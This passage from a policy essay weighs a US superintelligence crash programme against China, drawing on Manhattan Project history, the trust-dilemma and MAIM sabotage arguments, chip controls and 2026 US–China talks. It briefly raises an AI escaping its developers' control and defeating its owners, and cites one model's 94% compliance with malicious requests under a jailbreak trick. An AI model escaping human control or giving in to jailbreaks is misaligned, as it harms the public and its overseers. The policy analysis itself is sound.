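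If officials justify an AI programme by pointing to a rival's progress, they should write down what evidence about that rival would lead them to end it. The members of Congress who oversee the programme should see the evidence too, because its director has reasons to keep believing there is a race.

### An ally shut out and a rival alerted

The Americans treated even their closest ally as a possible competitor. Britain's MAUD report had persuaded Vannevar Bush to take the bomb seriously, but by early 1943 the Americans were ahead and had stopped sharing most of what they knew. Roosevelt and Churchill repaired the relationship in the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell others about it without each other's consent. Britain also let the president decide what commercial benefits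 it would get after the war.

Britain formally consented to the bomb's use against Japan in July 1945. A year later Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which ended nearly all atomic sharing with Britain. Most members had never heard of the Quebec Agreement, because it was secret. Britain started its own programme in 1947 and tested a bomb in 1952. An ally that lends chips or scientists to an AI programme would be wise to ask for a Senate-approved treaty.

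Secrecy also gave the Soviet Union a clue. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, guessed that the two countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A small Soviet programme began under Igor Kurchatov in 1943. Stalin turned it into a crash programme only after Hiroshima, and his scientists, with help from the spies at Los Alamos, tested a bomb in 1949. That summer the CIA had still thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in 1953.

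During those four years the United States had a very clear lead, but that did not produce an agreement. In 1946 Bernard Baruch, who had led the rubber inquiry, proposed at the United Nations that an international authority should control all dangerous atomic work. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

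### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence look necessary also make it extremely dangerous. It takes two premises from people who want to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the country that builds it first a decisive military advantage. This would require an AI able to defeat a nuclear deterrent and a very sudden jump in capability, since rivals could match a gradual improvement. The second is that governments understand this and care most about survival.

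If both premises are true, China has to regard an American project as a threat to its existence, and it may attack before the project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could avoid an attack. China might not understand what is at stake, but then the United States has nobody to race. The United States might hide its progress, which is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres. Or China might expect to win, which means the race is so close that neither side has time to be careful. Better security would stop China from stealing the work and erasing the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

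The same premises make it more likely that the developers lose control of the AI, because a sudden jump leaves little time to test ways of controlling it. Losing control would also be worse, since a system that could defeat the world's armies could defeat its owners. If the developers keep control, a few people gain that power over their own country. Forethought saw this danger in a single project, and Katzke and Futerman think it could end the democracy that the race was supposed to defend.

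Supporters of racing often reply that countries have no choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. Katzke and Futerman think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model. If even the winner is likely to face war or disaster, a country that trusts its rival to hold back would rather hold back too. They call this situation a trust dilemma and illustrate it with invented scores, where higher is better.

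| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If China holds back, the United States scores 10 by also holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both sides holding back is therefore stable, but so is a race. If racing alone scored 12 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever China did, and the table would show a prisoner's dilemma.

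The scores also determine how much trust each side needs. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back then scores 10*p* on average, and racing scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But if mutual restraint scored 3 instead of 10, each side would have to be more than 50% sure that the other would hold back.

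Katzke and Futerman's argument is most effective against someone like Aschenbrenner, who accepts both premises. It doesn't prove that the two governments score the outcomes this way. In one of their own examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. A government that feared both outcomes equally would build it. They also expect inspectors to be able to distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. But companies now use much the same chips to serve customers and to automate their research, so a satellite photograph of a data centre won't show which one it is being used for.

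Repairing software threatens nobody's survival, but a rival might not believe that a programme is only making repairs. A secret list of unrepaired flaws in software used worldwide looks a lot like a stock of weapons. A repair programme should therefore release its fixes abroad as quickly as at home.

### Sabotage as a threat and as a policy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that satellites could easily spot a national project at a remote, guarded site, and that China would not wait to see whether it succeeded. Chinese agents could spy on the project, hack its computers to spoil training runs, or damage its power supply. As a last resort, China could bomb the data centres.

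They also think this threat could help keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, each superpower would hold back from a bid for dominance because it expected the others to sabotage the attempt. Governments would make clear which activities might provoke sabotage, above all letting AI systems design their successors without people involved. They would start with mild responses to warn a rival before doing anything worse.

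The Allies sabotaged Germany's nuclear programme in much this way. Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at the Vemork heavy-water plant in February 1943, American bombers attacked the plant that November, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining heavy water in February 1944. The Allies needed three attacks over a year to cut off the heavy water from one plant, while already at war with Germany, and Germany was not close to building a bomb. The United States never attacked the Soviet programme between 1945 and 1949, although some Americans wanted to.

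In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to several critics of MAIM. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND worry that a country with poor intelligence might attack too early. They also doubt that the threat of attack would deter anyone, because a government would lose its project whether it stopped voluntarily or a rival wrecked it, so it might as well carry on. David Abecassis, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks AI could improve itself within days or weeks, before a rival had time to react. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether governments would have the foresight to act at all.

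Hendrycks and Khoja reply, fairly, that poor intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that most projections have AI taking months or years to improve itself to superintelligence, and that a country determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. Their argument that the threat can stay somewhat vague is less convincing. They point out that vague threats seem to deter cyberattacks on the American power grid, but everyone recognises those as attacks. Training a model is ordinary business, and a company might cross a vague line without its government knowing.

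In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, especially while many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. Sabotage by hackers therefore looks much more likely than bombing, at least early on. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think obvious signs of runaway progress in a rival's laboratories might change leaders' minds.

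A programme's planners can't yet rely on a clear American policy for deterring theft and sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls this a significant gap. It recommends detailed, mostly secret rules for officials and a short public warning that leaves rivals unsure of the exact response. Officials would need to agree on both before opening a large, visible site.

### The case for staying ahead

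People who want to race doubt that Beijing would hold back. Chhabra (2025), a former White House official who now works for Anthropic, told a Senate hearing that the Chinese Communist Party wants to dominate critical technologies and is not interested in coexistence. If that is right, an American government that held back, trusting China to do the same, would receive the payoff of zero in Katzke and Futerman's table.

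They also argue that a country with a clear lead can be more cautious. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that in a close race, companies would rush out models without proper testing and governments would be afraid to regulate them. Anthropic thinks that tighter chip controls, and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train models on the outputs of American ones, could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It expects China to be more willing to discuss safety if it is behind. It also considers Chinese laboratories less careful than American ones. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for American models.

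Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it would gain from the policies it recommends. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding objects that armed forces took decades to get most of the benefit from electricity, and will probably take a long time to do the same with AI. He isn't convinced that a large American lead is safer, and he expects tighter chip controls to undermine cooperation. Ding is probably right that armies change slowly, but OpenAI's faster progress since February makes it risky to assume that the capabilities will also take decades to develop.

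Aschenbrenner would use part of an American lead to work on safety, and would also use the lead to negotiate with China from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes China won't strike first and that Washington will want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that Washington will want to. The American atomic monopoly is also a discouraging precedent for negotiating from strength.

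A lead might even make the other side more reckless. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose to race or to pause. The model assumes a 15% chance of a catastrophe that ruins both countries if the winner raced, and no chance if the winner paused. Its results depend heavily on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely.

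Suppose that a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning is good, that the loser gets nothing, and that both sides have a fairly good idea of what it takes to build superintelligence. If the countries are evenly matched, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable in the model. If one country has a large enough lead to win 88% of the time when both pause, it still prefers to pause, but the other country races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The chance of catastrophe is then about 6%, since the racing country wins 38% of the time and there is a 15% risk of catastrophe when it does. The chance would be 15% in a mutual race and zero in a mutual pause.

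In this example, a lead protects the country that has it if the countries can't trust each other, but it can also cause them to break a pause they might otherwise have kept. The model has only one round, whereas real governments could change course after seeing what the other side was doing. Its numbers are assumptions, and different ones can reverse the result.

Even if a lead is worth having, the United States may not need a merged project to get one. Chip controls, which Anthropic wants, are another way, and pooling the companies' computing might add only a few months. The United States also doesn't have to neglect safety to stay ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that concrete safety proposals would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%.

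### What China is doing

China is racing to make its own chips. Anthropic reports that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. In December 2025 Reuters described a secret effort, coordinated by Huawei and the government, to build a rival to the Dutch company ASML's most advanced machine for printing chips. People familiar with the effort compared it to the Manhattan Project. Engineers in Shenzhen had a prototype, but it had not yet made a working chip, and the government was aiming for one in 2028. Such a machine is a much better goal for a crash programme than superintelligence, because ASML has already built one, engineers can test the chips it makes, and Chinese chip makers are waiting for it. In the meantime China is short of compute. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

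It is much less clear that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign of it. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost the whole story of such a race. They also warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe the story. China's AI+ Initiative mainly aims to spread AI through the economy. But Roussel and colleagues note that in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. Public statements also would not reveal a secret state programme.

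### Chip controls and talks in autumn 2026

The US government is restricting China's computing while also talking to Beijing. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called for AI safeguards at the White House on 24 September 2026, while President Trump resisted curbs. But the two governments agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*. They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", which could cause confusion in any later treaty about superintelligence.

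The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). They remained far apart, with Trump rejecting global AI regulation and Xi calling for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

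A new American chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that one of these laboratories, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved after the meeting.

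The safety channel is probably the most useful result of these talks for a crash programme. Officials could use it to explain a sudden burst of activity before Beijing drew its own conclusions. But nothing the two sides have announced would let either check what the other is training.

### Sharing the project with other countries

The United States could build superintelligence with its allies instead of alone. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for this, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that 11 countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could invest and join later. Members would need the project's approval for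 any training run of their own above 10²⁷ FLOP, a limit just above GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute.

The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds. The other founders would have 15%, so all nine founders together would have 67%, only just enough. Half the compute would be outside the United States. Every founder would have access to switches that shut down the data centres and would hold part of the encrypted weights.

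A shared project would make it harder for one government to misuse the result, and it could give the United States more secure supplies of chips and chip-making machines. It would probably be slower, because nine governments would have to agree on money, staff and sites. Intelsat launched its first satellite within eight months of its interim agreement, but an American company had already ordered the satellite. The permanent agreement did not take effect until 1973. A shared AI project that had to move quickly would likewise need an interim agreement and would have to start from one company's existing models.

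The plan might not reassure China much. Beijing would see the United States and eight friendly countries building superintelligence under rules that let Washington win most votes. A share of the profits would do little to calm a government that fears for its survival, so Katzke and Futerman's warning about war applies almost as strongly to this plan as to a purely American project. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished. Its author tentatively supports it but has grown more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

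Rendall and colleagues recommend giving away safety research, a smaller step that a government could start without a treaty. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. For much the same reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons. A crash programme could share its methods for controlling AI, as long as they didn't also show a rival how to make a model more capable.

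### What to watch for

No single observation would show whether China is racing, but several together should change a planner's mind.

| What to watch | Favours the view that China will race anyway | Favours the view that restraint could work |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The state moves chips from companies to a few guarded sites | Most chips keep serving ordinary customers |
| Researchers | Leading scientists stop publishing and travelling | They keep publishing and attend safety meetings |
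| Safety channel | Beijing uses it only to complain about chip controls | Beijing reports an accident of its own |
| Inspections | Beijing refuses even a limited trial | Beijing offers access to a data centre in return for the same |
| An American delay | Chinese laboratories speed up | They delay a comparable training run |

Some of these signs have innocent explanations. For example, Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private, but the laboratories may simply want to charge for them. Hacking that spoils training runs would suggest that Hendrycks and colleagues are right about sabotage, though intruders who only copy weights are probably trying to catch up.

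Chinese analysts can watch the United States for the same signs. If the leading American companies merged, moved their researchers to a secure site and stopped publishing, Beijing would have good reason to conclude that the Americans were racing, whatever Washington told it through the safety channel.
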